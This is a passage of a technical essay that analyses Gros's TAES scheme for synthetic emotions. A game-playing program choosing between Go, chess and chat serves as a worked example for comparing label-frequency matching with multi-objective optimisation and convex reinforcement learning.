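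In many other designs for synthetic emotions, an event puts the robot in a state such as anger, and the state then drives its actions. The programmer has to specify which events trigger which state. In TAES, a label affects the program's actions only indirectly. If a game of chess is labeled boring, the program raises its estimate of how often chess is boring, which changes how likely it is to choose chess again.

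### From labels to selection probabilities

The agent starts by counting labels. If 30 of its last 100 games of Go were satisfying, 60 challenging and 10 boring, it records Go as (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The fraction of episodes of activity $a$ that receive label $i$ is $p_i^a$. These estimates are uncertain at first.

The agent then calculates its overall experience. If it chooses activity $a$ with selection probability $q_a$, a fraction

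$$E_i = \sum_a q_a\,p_i^a$$

of all its episodes will receive label $i$.

The designer chooses the character $C$, a list of target frequencies that add up to 1. Two programs with the same abilities but different characters will divide their time differently, which Gros sees as the counterpart of human personality. The agent looks for the selection probabilities that bring its experience $E$ as close as possible to its character, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(C\,\|\,E)$. Gros does not specify the order of the two distributions for this step, and $C$ comes first in the calculations below.

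An agent of this kind has a target for satisfaction and treats exceeding it as an error. If its character sets the target for boredom at 10%, it will seek out dull games when it has had too few. That seems odd for boredom but sensible for relaxation, Gros's other name for the same label.

### Go, chess and chat

The table gives an agent's character and, with invented numbers, how often each activity receives each label.

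| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Go | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chat | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose first that the program can only play games, and chooses Go with probability $q$ and chess otherwise. Its experience is then

$$E = (0.5 - 0.2q,\; 0.2 + 0.4q,\; 0.3 - 0.2q).$$

The program would have to play only chess to be satisfied half of the time, split its games equally between chess and Go to be challenged 40% of the time, and play only Go to be bored just 10% of the time. Minimising the divergence gives a compromise of about 58% Go and 42% chess. With this mix, 38% of its games are satisfying, 43% challenging and 18% boring, and the remaining divergence is 0.040 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the two distributions were swapped in the divergence, the best mix would contain about 64% Go.

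Once the program can also chat, it can match its character exactly by choosing Go and chat half of the time each:

$$0.5 \times (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) + 0.5 \times (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).$$

The program stops playing chess completely. Go and chat are each boring 10% of the time, which is exactly the target, so any chess would make the program bored too often.

The designer needed only the chat room's three frequencies to add it. She did not change the character or compare a chat with a won game, so the scheme is easy to extend, as Gros asked. But adding the chat room reduces chess from 42% of episodes to none, even though the games have not changed.

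TAES does not always produce variety either. An agent with character (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) wants to be challenged in 70% of its episodes, which is more than any of the three activities provides, so it gets closest by playing Go every time.

### A rule that finds the mix

Gros leaves open how the agent should carry out the minimisation. A simple rule is to multiply each selection probability by a factor that depends on how well the activity supplies what is missing:

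$$q_a^{\text{new}} = q_a \sum_i \frac{C_i\,p_i^a}{E_i}.$$

The ratio $C_i/E_i$ is above 1 for a label that the agent gets too rarely and below 1 for one it gets too often. If the program starts by choosing the three activities equally often, its experience is (0.5, 0.333, 0.167) and the ratios are 1, 1.2 and 0.6. The factor for Go is therefore

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 1.08,$$

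which raises its selection probability from 0.333 to 0.36. The factor for chess is 0.92 and the factor for chat is exactly 1. Weighted by the old probabilities, the factors always average 1, so the new probabilities still add up to 1. The program then recalculates its experience and repeats the step.

| Steps | Go | Chess | Chat | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.022 |
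| 1 | 0.360 | 0.307 | 0.333 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.467 | 0.173 | 0.360 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.025 | 0.480 | 0.0001 |

The rule comes from other fields. Cover (1984), in *An algorithm for maximizing expected log investment return*, used it to divide an investor's money among stocks. In that version, the labels are possible states of the market, the character gives their probabilities, and the activities are stocks that pay different amounts in each state. Statisticians use the same rule to estimate the proportions in which known distributions are mixed in a data set. Yu (2010) explains in *Improved EM for Mixture Proportions with Applications to Nonparametric ML Estimation* that no step makes the fit worse, and that the rule converges to the best fit if every proportion starts above zero.

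Yu warns that convergence can be very slow when the distributions overlap heavily. In the example, chess disappears slowly because every factor gets close to 1 as experience approaches character. The delay does little harm because the mismatch is tiny by then.

A probability of zero stays at zero, however, because the rule only multiplies. A program that had settled on 58% Go and 42% chess would never try the new chat room unless the designer first gave chat a small probability. The factor for chat would then be about 1.15, so its share would grow. The designer can test any new activity before adding it by calculating its factor at the agent's current best mix. If the factor is above 1, some amount of the activity would bring experience closer to character. The agent that wants constant challenge stays with Go because, when it only plays Go, the factors for chess and chat are 0.87 and 0.80,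 both below 1.

An agent that has dropped chess also stops learning about it. Chess might become more challenging if stronger opponents joined the server, but the agent would still be using its old estimates. Gros therefore allows for some exploration. In the example, playing chess in 5% of episodes and splitting the rest equally between Go and chat raises the divergence only to 0.0006.

### Drives and short runs

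Selection probabilities control the long-run average, but the agent's recent experience can be quite different. Gros gives the example of a program that the server repeatedly matches with weak opponents, so that it has a long run of boring games. For such cases he defines a drive for each label,

$$M_i = C_i - p_i(N),$$

where $p_i(N)$ is the fraction of the last $N$ episodes that received label $i$. When a drive becomes large, the agent can choose an activity directly. If seven of its last ten episodes were satisfying, two challenging and one boring, the drives are −0.2, +0.2 and 0. The program is short of challenges, so it plays Go, which is challenging most often.

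Chance alone makes large drives common. If each episode has a 10% chance of being boring, the boring fraction of ten episodes has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10}} \approx 0.095,$$

or 9.5 percentage points, which is almost as large as the target. About 35% of such runs contain no boring episode at all, and 7% contain three or more. An agent that is supposed to match its character over an afternoon cannot rely on random choice.

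One remedy is to space the activities more evenly. *Deterministic Discrete Denoising* (Suzuki, Kurebayashi and Yamashita, 2025) adapts a method called herding to generate text and images. Herding keeps a running total of how far each option has fallen behind its target and always picks the one furthest behind. Over $T$ choices, its error shrinks as $1/T$, whereas the error of random draws shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. For a choice between two options, *Herded Gibbs Sampling* (2013) proves that the number of times each comes up is never more than one away from its target. With a target of half Go and half chat, any ten episodes would include between four and six games of Go.

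But the agent chooses only the activity, and whether the episode is satisfying still depends partly on luck. Alternating strictly between Go and chat reduces the standard deviation of satisfaction over ten episodes from 15.8 points to 14.5, but doesn't reduce it for boredom, which is equally likely in both. Gros's drives can do better because they respond to the labels the episodes actually received.

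The drives work only if the activities differ enough. Gros notes that the agent needs an activity whose labels are concentrated on one criterion. It also needs activities on both sides of the target. In the example, no activity is boring less than 10% of the time, so after a run of dull games the program can only keep choosing Go and chat until the average recovers. After a run with no dull games, it could play chess. If it did so regularly, it would be bored more than 10% of the time in the long run, because no activity could offset the boredom chess adds. The drives would then pull the agent's experience away from its character.

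### Two ways to add rewards

An agent may also earn ordinary rewards, such as the credits in the earlier example. If it wins half its games, Go earns an average of 5 credits an hour and chat earns 6, so an agent that only maximized credits would always chat.

One of Gros's suggestions is to give credits more weight when they come from activities that suit the agent's character. He measures how well activity $a$ suits it by

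$$D_a = \sum_i C_i \ln\frac{C_i}{p_i^a},$$

which is 0.093 for Go, 0.109 for chat and 0.167 for chess. He does not say how the weight should depend on $D_a$. If a designer multiplies the credits by $e^{-kD_a}$ and sets $k = 1$, an hour of Go is worth 4.6 and an hour of chat 5.4, so chat still wins. Go overtakes it only if $k$ is above about 11.5. The designer's choice of $k$ therefore determines how many credits the agent will give up for an activity that suits it.

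This measure also scores each activity separately, so Go and chat both look like imperfect matches, although together they match the character perfectly. An activity that was never boring would score worst, because its divergence from a character with any boredom in it is infinite. The divergence is also infinite when the agent has tried an activity only a few times and has not yet had a boring episode. A designer can avoid this by starting every count slightly above zero.

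The agent now has two conflicting goals, to collect weighted credits and to align its experience with its character. Gros proposes either ranking them or seeking a Pareto-optimal compromise. If alignment ranked first, the agent would do half Go and half chat regardless of the credits, since no other mix matches its character exactly.

His other suggestion is to make reward one more criterion with its own target frequency, so that the designer no longer needs a formula for weighting credits. If the target for rewarding episodes is 20%, she could shrink the other targets in proportion, to 40% satisfying, 32% challenging and 8% boring. But the agent then has a target for how often it earns something, regardless of the amount, and will avoid paid work once it earns more often than that, which someone who uses it to earn credits would probably not want.

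### One label for each episode

The frequencies must add up to 1, so every episode needs exactly one label, but Gros's definitions do not guarantee this. If a program comes back from a nearly lost position and wins, the game is both satisfying and challenging. A game in which its chance of winning never fell below 70% is boring, but the program probably won it, which would make it satisfying too. A game in which the program steadily falls behind and loses may fit none of the three definitions.

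Suppose the program wins six of ten games, two of them easily and three after nearly losing, and its four defeats get no label. If "satisfying" takes precedence over the other labels, six games are satisfying and none is challenging or boring. If it comes last, one game is satisfying, three are challenging and two are boring. The order of precedence can therefore change how much of an activity the agent chooses, even though it has nothing to do with what the agent is supposed to want. Making reward a fourth criterion adds to the problem, because the games that earn credits are the ones the program wins.

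A designer could instead treat each criterion as a separate yes-or-no question with its own target, so that a game could be both satisfying and boring. The targets would no longer have to add up to 1. She could minimise the sum of the divergences, one for each question, and a version of the multiplication rule would still find the best mix. This seems clearly better than Gros's version, though somewhat more complicated.

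### Episodes and hours

TAES counts every episode equally, regardless of length. If an agent chooses hour-long games of Go and ten-minute chats equally often, it finds half of its episodes satisfying, as its character requires, but those episodes fill only 36% of its time. Challenging episodes make up 40% of its episodes but fill 54% of its time.

The drives have the same limitation because they are computed over a fixed number of past episodes. Ten chats take less than two hours and ten games of Go take ten hours, so the period they cover depends on what the agent has been doing.

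If the designer wants the character to describe hours rather than selections, she can simply apply the same calculation to time shares and then convert the result into selection probabilities. Neither version is obviously right, because an hour-long boring game may be worse than a ten-minute boring chat without being six times as bad.

### More activities than criteria

With three activities, the example has a single best answer. But suppose the program can also review games with visitors, and that reviewing is satisfying, challenging and boring in exactly the proportions of its character. It could match its character by dividing its episodes equally between Go and chat, by reviewing games all day, or by any combination of the two. The multiplication rule leaves each of these mixes unchanged, because every factor is already 1, so the mix the program ends up with depends on the one it started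 with.

This is a general risk when activities outnumber criteria. *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026), which applies Cover's rule to the mixture of topics in a document, restates a condition that guarantees a unique answer. In TAES, the condition is that no activity's frequencies can be a weighted combination of the others', where the weights may be negative. Four activities and three criteria can never meet it.

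With three criteria, an agent also never needs more than three activities to achieve any experience within its reach. A program with 20 abilities could ignore 17 of them and still match its character as well as possible. More criteria would give the agent reasons to use more of its abilities. This supports Gros's claim, which he argues on other grounds, that an agent needs more kinds of emotion as its options multiply.

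The designer can also break the ties herself. If she values variety, she could have the agent choose the most even of the mixes that match equally well. Or she could have it choose the one that earns the most credits, so that reward would influence the choice without conflicting with character. Gros mentions neither rule, but an agent with many activities would need one like them.

### Labelling a chat

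The numbers for the chat room assumed that the program can tell a satisfying chat from a boring one. Gros's example of a boring game, in which the chance of winning stays above 70%, does not apply to a chat, which has no winner. He claims only that his tests based on win probability and search trees suit any two-player game without luck in which both players can see everything. That covers Go and chess but not the chat room, which was his reason for wanting a general scheme.

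Some of the tests carry over. The program can class a chat as challenging if the positions visitors send in produce widely branched trees, and as boring if the chat goes on too long. Satisfaction needs a new test, such as whether the program answered the visitor's last question. A designer who adds an activity may have to write new tests for it as well as record its frequencies.

Her choice of test affects how the agent spends its time. Suppose she raises the standard for a satisfying chat, so that ten chats in every hundred change from satisfying to challenging. Chat then has the frequencies (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the mix that matches the character changes from half Go to one third Go:

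$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).$$

The agent would play a third less Go because of a decision about how to grade conversations. With TAES, the designer doesn't have to compare a game with a chat directly, but she does have to make sure that "satisfying" means something similar in both.

### The state of testing

Neither of Gros's two papers on TAES reports a simulation. He presents the scheme partly as a hypothesis to guide brain research and partly as a step towards synthetic emotions, but he doesn't claim that it corresponds to particular brain processes. Gros wrote in the 2021 paper that detailed protocols for testing it are "yet to be developed". No test under the scheme's name appears to have been published since.

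Gros outlines a possible test with people. The experimenters would assess each participant's character, then let her choose how often to do each of several similar tasks. One task might be complex but only mildly challenging, while another might look simple but be rather difficult. If the statistics of her choices matched her character, the result would agree with TAES. Gros warns that a person's wish for a challenge may vary a great deal from moment to moment, since the theory fixes only its long-run average. Any experiment would have to last long enough to average out these swings.

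A match would be fairly weak evidence. Someone who says she likes challenges and then chooses challenging tasks would fit almost any theory of motivation, including utility maximisation. A better test would be to change what the tasks offer and see whether her choices shift to compensate.

A hypothetical participant, who has the character and options in the example, plays Go in half of her episodes and chats in the other half. The experimenters then find her stronger opponents, so that Go becomes challenging 80% of the time and satisfying only 10%. TAES predicts that she will cut Go to a third of her episodes, because that is now enough to make 40% of all her episodes challenging, which is the share she wants. If she instead wanted as many challenges as possible, and valued them enough to make up for the lost satisfaction, she would play more Go.

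## Where the two approaches agree and where they differ

A TAES agent makes the divergence between its character and its experience as small as it can. With the character first, the divergence is the difference between two sums:

$$D(C\,\|\,E) = \sum_i C_i\ln C_i - \sum_i C_i\ln E_i.$$

The agent cannot change the first sum, because the designer has fixed its character. It therefore minimises the divergence by maximising the second sum, which is the logarithm of

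$$E_1^{C_1}\,E_2^{C_2}\cdots E_m^{C_m}.$$

This is the weighted product from multi-objective optimisation, with each criterion's frequency in place of a utility and its target in place of a weight. In the Go, chess and chat example, half Go and half chat gives $0.5^{0.5} \times 0.4^{0.4} \times 0.1^{0.1} \approx 0.389$, while the best mix of Go and chess gives 0.374.

Gros regards the two approaches as compatible, but the algebra supports the stronger claim that TAES is itself a multi-objective method, with criteria instead of activities as its objectives. If every game of Go were labeled "Go" and every chat "chat", experience would be the list of selection probabilities, and the agent would choose each activity at exactly its target frequency.

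Frequencies suit the product better than scores do. The product needs a meaningful zero, which a score for Go or chat may lack, but a frequency of zero means "never". Frequencies also add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. Every mix is therefore Pareto-optimal on the criteria, even one that is all chess, and the targets alone determine the choice.

The product also rises with every frequency, including the frequency of boredom. In effect, boredom is a good with a weight of 0.1, and the agent limits it only because boring episodes replace satisfying and challenging ones.

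### Whether TAES has an overall objective

One could object that TAES has the scale its agents are supposed to lack, since the divergence is a single number that ranks every possible mix. Gros himself calls aligning experience with character the agent's "overall objective function".

But this objective ranks long-run mixes of activities, while the agent lacks a utility for single activities. Go alone suits the agent's character slightly better than chat alone, but an even split suits it better than either. An agent that satisfied the independence axiom and preferred Go to chat would also prefer Go to a coin toss between the two, whereas the TAES agent prefers to choose by tossing a coin each time.

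The weighted product over activities breaks the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in the same way. Pitis points out that if the designer applies a curved function such as a logarithm to each value before adding them up, the resulting preferences no longer satisfy those axioms.

#### Why a fixed reward fails

Suppose a designer tries to get the even split by paying the agent $r_G$ for each game of Go and $r_C$ for each chat. If it plays Go in a fraction $q$ of its episodes, it earns on average

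$$q\,r_G + (1-q)\,r_C.$$

If $r_G$ is larger, the agent should only play Go, and if $r_C$ is larger, it should only chat. The even split is best only when the two rewards are equal, and then every other split is just as good.

Rewarding labels instead of activities does not help. Go and chat are boring equally often, so their average rewards are equal only if satisfying and challenging episodes get the same reward. If that reward is 1 and boring episodes get 0, Go and chat each average 0.9 and chess averages 0.7. The agent then drops chess, as it should, but has no reason to prefer an even split between Go and chat to a year of Go.

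Unlike a fixed reward, a utility function over whole histories can score a month of episodes by the divergence between the character and the frequencies of that month's labels, with lower divergence giving a higher score. An agent that maximises the expected score is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, except that it must keep a count of past labels. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, similarly translate any problem of this kind with a fixed number of steps into an equivalent standard problem with an extended set of states.

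So TAES does not avoid utility functions altogether. But this is a weak objection to it, because every behaviour fits some utility function over histories, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Such a function exists whether or not anyone had to decide how many chats are worth a game of Go.

### Reinforcement learning with a target distribution

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied objectives like Gros's for years, mostly without reference to emotions. They describe an agent's behaviour by its occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. In standard reinforcement learning, the objective is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by a fixed reward. "Convex" or "concave-utility" reinforcement learning allows the objective to be a curved function of the frequencies, such as their divergence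 from a target.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed reward can reproduce some of these objectives. Any fixed reward has at least one best policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But some objectives have no such best policy. A simple example is an agent that should divide its episodes between Go and chat.

Changing the rewards over time does work. Zahavy and colleagues set up a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other revises the rewards based on the agent's behaviour so far. The average of the successive policies approaches the optimum, so a designer can use any algorithm that solves the standard problem as a component.

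Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, give an earlier version of the method. The agent estimates its current frequencies, sets each reward to the rate at which the objective would rise with that frequency, finds the best policy for those rewards, and adds a little of it to the mix. For TAES, the reward for label $i$ is $C_i/E_i$. Starting from equal thirds of Go, chess and chat, and moving a tenth of the way towards the best activity each time, the agent gets these results:

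| Go, chess, chat (%) | Average reward for Go | For chess | For chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| 46, 27, 27 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

After two steps towards Go, the best activity is chat. Once experience matches character, every reward is 1, so even chess is rewarded as much as the other activities. A designer therefore cannot fix the rewards at their final values and expect the agent to keep the right mix.

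Gros's drives resemble the rewards in an older method from this family, an algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for imitating an expert. As Zahavy and colleagues describe it, the reward for a state is how often the expert visits it minus how often the agent does. A drive is also a target frequency minus a recent one, so an agent could use its drives as rewards for learning. However, it would then minimise the squared distance to its character instead of the divergence.

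Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, come closest to Gros in letting a designer set the target distribution. A roboticist could give dangerous states a low target. They put the actual distribution first in the divergence, so the reward is the logarithm of the target minus the logarithm of the current frequency. An agent that maximised only the first term would head for whatever the target makes most common, so in the running example it would always chat. In tests on simulated and real tasks, agents trained to match a distribution explored faster and adapted more quickly to new tasks than agents trained with earlier methods.

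#### Average mixes and actual ones

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm outputs a mixture of policies. The agent draws one at the start and follows it from then on. If the mixture were half "always play Go" and half "always chat", the expected mix of activities would match the character exactly, but each run would consist of a single activity. The average divergence over such runs is about 0.10.

Mutti and colleagues argue that researchers have often ignored this difference, although a policy that is optimal on average can do significantly worse in a single run, such as when a company deploys a trading strategy once. They bound the loss by a quantity that falls with the square root of the number of runs. A TAES agent that draws a new activity for each episode largely avoids the problem over many episodes.

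Short runs can also make the average divergence infinite. When the character is the first argument of the divergence, a single run without any boredom is enough. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) handles objectives of this type by adding a small constant to the frequencies, and Hazan and colleagues do the same for entropy.

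Discounting can also distort the mix. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines occupancy so that later visits count for less. If every episode counts half as much as the one before, an agent that plays one game of Go and then chats forever has a discounted mix of half Go and half chat. A designer who wants lasting variety should use undiscounted frequencies or a discount factor very close to 1.

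#### What this research adds to TAES

TAES treats the label frequencies of each activity as fixed. But a Go server might match the program with stronger opponents whenever it wins, so choosing to play today would affect how challenging Go is tomorrow. Reinforcement learning covers such cases because the agent's actions can change its state.

The optimisation is also easier than it looks. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that matching an expert's distribution is a convex problem when the unknowns are frequencies, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the environment and the policies, their best algorithm needs roughly four times as many runs to halve the permitted error, the same growth rate as in standard reinforcement learning.

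In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an agent's objective. They give the most general form of the link between the two approaches by proving that functions of the occupancy measure can express exactly the same rankings of policies as multi-objective methods that apply a function to the average totals. But the translation may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is 100,000 reward functions, whereas TAES needs only one frequency for each criterion.

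These results make the matching step in TAES credible. They provide little evidence about the labels, because the targets in this literature are usually even coverage of states or an expert's recorded behavior, which don't require anyone to judge whether a conversation was satisfying.

### What the designer has to supply

The two approaches ask the designer for different information:

| | Weighted product over activities | TAES |
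|---|---|---|
| For each activity | A utility function and a weight | Tests that assign labels, unless existing tests apply |
| For the agent as a whole | Nothing more | A list of criteria and a target for each |
| Measured by the agent | Its score on each activity | How often each activity gets each label |

For an agent with 20 activities, the product needs 20 utility functions and 19 independent weights, since the last weight follows from the others. TAES with three criteria needs only two independent targets, but it needs up to 60 tests if no two activities share any. TAES saves work when activities are similar enough to share tests.

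Both methods imply exchange rates. For an agent that only chats, and is satisfied 70% of the time and challenged 20%, the ratios $C_i/E_i$ make one more challenging episode worth 2.8 more satisfying ones. The rate is one to one when experience matches character. The designer never states these rates, because they follow from her targets and the agent's current mix of experiences. She does set another rate whenever she writes a test, because a satisfying chat counts exactly as much as a satisfying game.

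Targets may still be easier to give than utilities. Someone who doesn't know how many answers make up for a lost game might readily say she wants a challenge in four episodes out of ten. She could also take the targets from a record, such as a labelled month of an experienced operator's work. Lee and colleagues suggest learning the target distribution from data about human preferences.

But characters can be incomparable too. The designer may think neither (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) nor (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) is better, and may still think so after a slight improvement to one of them. Yet the first requires 50% Go and the second 62.5%. A 5-point change in the target moves the mix by 12.5 points because a game of Go is only 40 points more likely than a chat to be challenging. If it were only 10 points more likely, the same change would move the mix by 50 points. The designer makes fewer judgements with TAES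 than with the weighted product, but each one can have a larger effect.

### Whether new activities are easier to add

Gros's claim that new activities are easy to add under TAES rests on a comparison with a rule based on win rates. That rule is a weak competitor, because multi-objective optimisation gives the chat room its own utility function and so doesn't require a win rate for it.

How much work TAES saves the designer depends on the new activity. If the designer adds draughts, the tests for Go and chess apply without change, because Gros designed them for any two-player game without luck or hidden information. The agent can play a hundred games and estimate the frequencies itself. With the weighted product, the designer would have to choose a utility function and a weight for draughts, so TAES is clearly easier here.

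The designer would have to fix the test for a challenge in backgammon, because a run of bad dice can sharply lower the program's chance of winning in a game that was never difficult. Writing the chat room's new test for satisfaction takes about as much work as writing a utility function for chat, although with TAES the designer still doesn't have to choose the weight.

An activity such as backing up the program's files may fit none of the criteria. The designer could add the criterion "useful", but she would then have to reduce the other targets and decide whether each existing activity, such as a game or a chat, is useful too. Adding an objective to the weighted product requires only one more utility function and a new set of weights.

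The effects of adding an activity are also harder to predict under TAES. When the chat room opens, the program stops playing chess. By contrast, with square-root utilities and a weighted product, a designer who gives chat a weight of 0.4 and scales down the other weights knows that Go and chess will each lose 40% of their time. So Gros's claim holds best for activities similar to those the agent already has, and even then the designer should check what the new one displaces.

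### Three hard cases

#### A rare emergency

Suppose that once in a thousand episodes an alarm warns of a fault that could destroy the server, and the agent can fix the fault in ten minutes. TAES treats the repair as one episode with one label. If the label is "satisfying", preventing the disaster counts only as much as one pleasant chat, and skipping the repair barely changes the agent's experience.

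A separate criterion for emergencies, with a target of 0.1%, is not enough. Ignoring every alarm would then make the divergence infinite, but ignoring half of them would raise it by only about 0.0002, a third of the increase from playing chess in 5% of episodes. And if alarms became twice as common, the agent would count the extra repairs as a departure from its character.

Part of the problem is measuring repairs as a share of all episodes. A designer who uses separate yes-or-no questions could instead measure the fraction of alarms the agent answers and set the target at 100%. The penalty for missing half would then be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, more than 3,000 times as large. The weighted product works well for the same reason. If one utility is the fraction of alarms answered and the others are proportional to the remaining time, any weight above about 0.1% on the first makes the agent answer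 every alarm.

A weighted sum can also account for how bad the disaster would be. Whether the server is worth 10,000 answered questions or 50,000, a repair takes no longer than one chat, so the exact exchange rate hardly matters. But large stakes can dominate the sum. If an hour on guard lowers the risk of a disaster worth 10,000 questions by 0.1 percentage points, that hour is worth 10 questions, while an hour of chat answers six. Unless guarding has diminishing returns, an agent maximizing the sum should spend all its time on guard.

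A hybrid agent avoids both problems by always answering alarms first and dividing the rest of its time by TAES. This also fits Gros's division of labour between drives and emotions in animals. Zahavy and colleagues extend their method to constraints, so an agent could also learn to match a distribution subject to a minimum rate of answered alarms.

#### A world in which nothing is boring

If every game and chat becomes interesting, no mix of them can produce the boredom that the agent's character still calls for in 10% of its episodes. The divergence with the character as its first argument is then infinite for every mix, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing between mixes.

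The result is stranger if one dull option remains. Suppose Go is now satisfying 40% of the time and challenging 60%, chat is satisfying 80% and challenging 20%, and the agent can also watch an empty queue, which is always boring. To match its character exactly, the agent must spend 55% of its episodes on Go, 35% on chat and 10% on the empty queue.

Making experience the first argument of the divergence helps only when the agent has no boring activity available. The agent then divides its episodes sensibly between Go and chat, with a divergence of 0.105. But if it can watch the queue, it will, because that reduces the divergence to zero.

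A defender of TAES could answer that the label also means "relaxing" and that a person with an exhausting job may well want some dull evenings, but the program does not get tired, so its designer would need another reason to aim for boredom. She could instead set the target to zero, which Gros ruled out in 2019 but permits in his 2021 version. If the character comes first, the agent then avoids boredom because boredom displaces other experiences. She could also treat 10% as a ceiling, so that the agent corrects its behaviour only when it is bored too often.

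Multi-objective optimisation handles this case more easily, because a designer can use the share of episodes that are *not* boring as a utility and have the agent maximise it. But if she wants the agent to get a limited amount of rest, she has to write a utility function that peaks at that amount, like the one Grafen gave his mink.

#### An activity that is better on every objective

Suppose a program earns 1 point on the Go objective for each hour of Go, 1 point on the chat objective for each hour of chat, and 1.2 points on each objective for each hour of teaching games, in which it plays and explains its moves to visitors. Spending time on anything else lowers both scores, so every multi-objective rule that favours higher scores assigns all of the program's time to teaching games. If the designer regrets the loss of variety, she values variety but did not include it as an objective.

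Under the original version of TAES, no activity can be better on every criterion, because the frequencies with which it is satisfying, challenging or boring must add up to 1. Suppose teaching games are satisfying 80% of the time, challenging 20% and never boring. An agent that already matches its character with half Go and half chat gains nothing by switching to them, even though they seem better than chat, which is less often satisfying and sometimes boring. If the agent takes up teaching games, it can keep an exact match only by adding chess to restore the missing boredom, spending half its time on Go, a third on teaching games and a sixth on chess.

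If an episode can have several labels, maximising the product and matching the targets no longer lead to the same choices. Suppose teaching games is satisfying in 90% of episodes and challenging in 90%, and no other activity does as well on either measure. An agent that maximises the weighted product of the two frequencies will choose only teaching games. An agent with targets of 50% and 40% will look for less satisfying and less challenging activities to bring the frequencies down to its targets. The two rules agreed when each episode had only one label because each satisfying episode then took the place of a challenging one.

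Defenders of Gros's approach can reply that an agent with enough satisfaction doesn't need more. Dima and colleagues prefer agents that meet an aspiration for a similar reason, since maximisers often take extreme actions. The reply works well when the frequencies themselves matter, as they may for a companion robot whose owner wants a particular personality, but poorly when visitors need answers and the agent passes up a way to help more of them.

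As a compromise, the designer could set minimum frequencies, requiring satisfaction in at least 50% of episodes and a challenge in at least 40%, and let the agent maximise something else within those limits. Teaching games would meet both requirements, and the agent would have no reason to reduce its satisfaction.

The same device provides another way to include credits. Suppose Go and chess earn 1 credit an episode and chat earns 2. If the designer subtracts the divergence from the credits, she must say how many credits a unit of divergence is worth. A rate of 13.5, for example, leads to 40% Go and 60% chat, but few people could say whether 13.5 is reasonable. If she instead has the agent maximize credits and requires a challenge in at least 35% of episodes, it chooses Go for 37.5% of episodes and chat for the rest. She can also see that lowering the requirement by one percentage point would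 earn the agent 0.025 more credits per episode. She still has to decide whether the extra challenge is worth the lost credits, but both are in familiar units.
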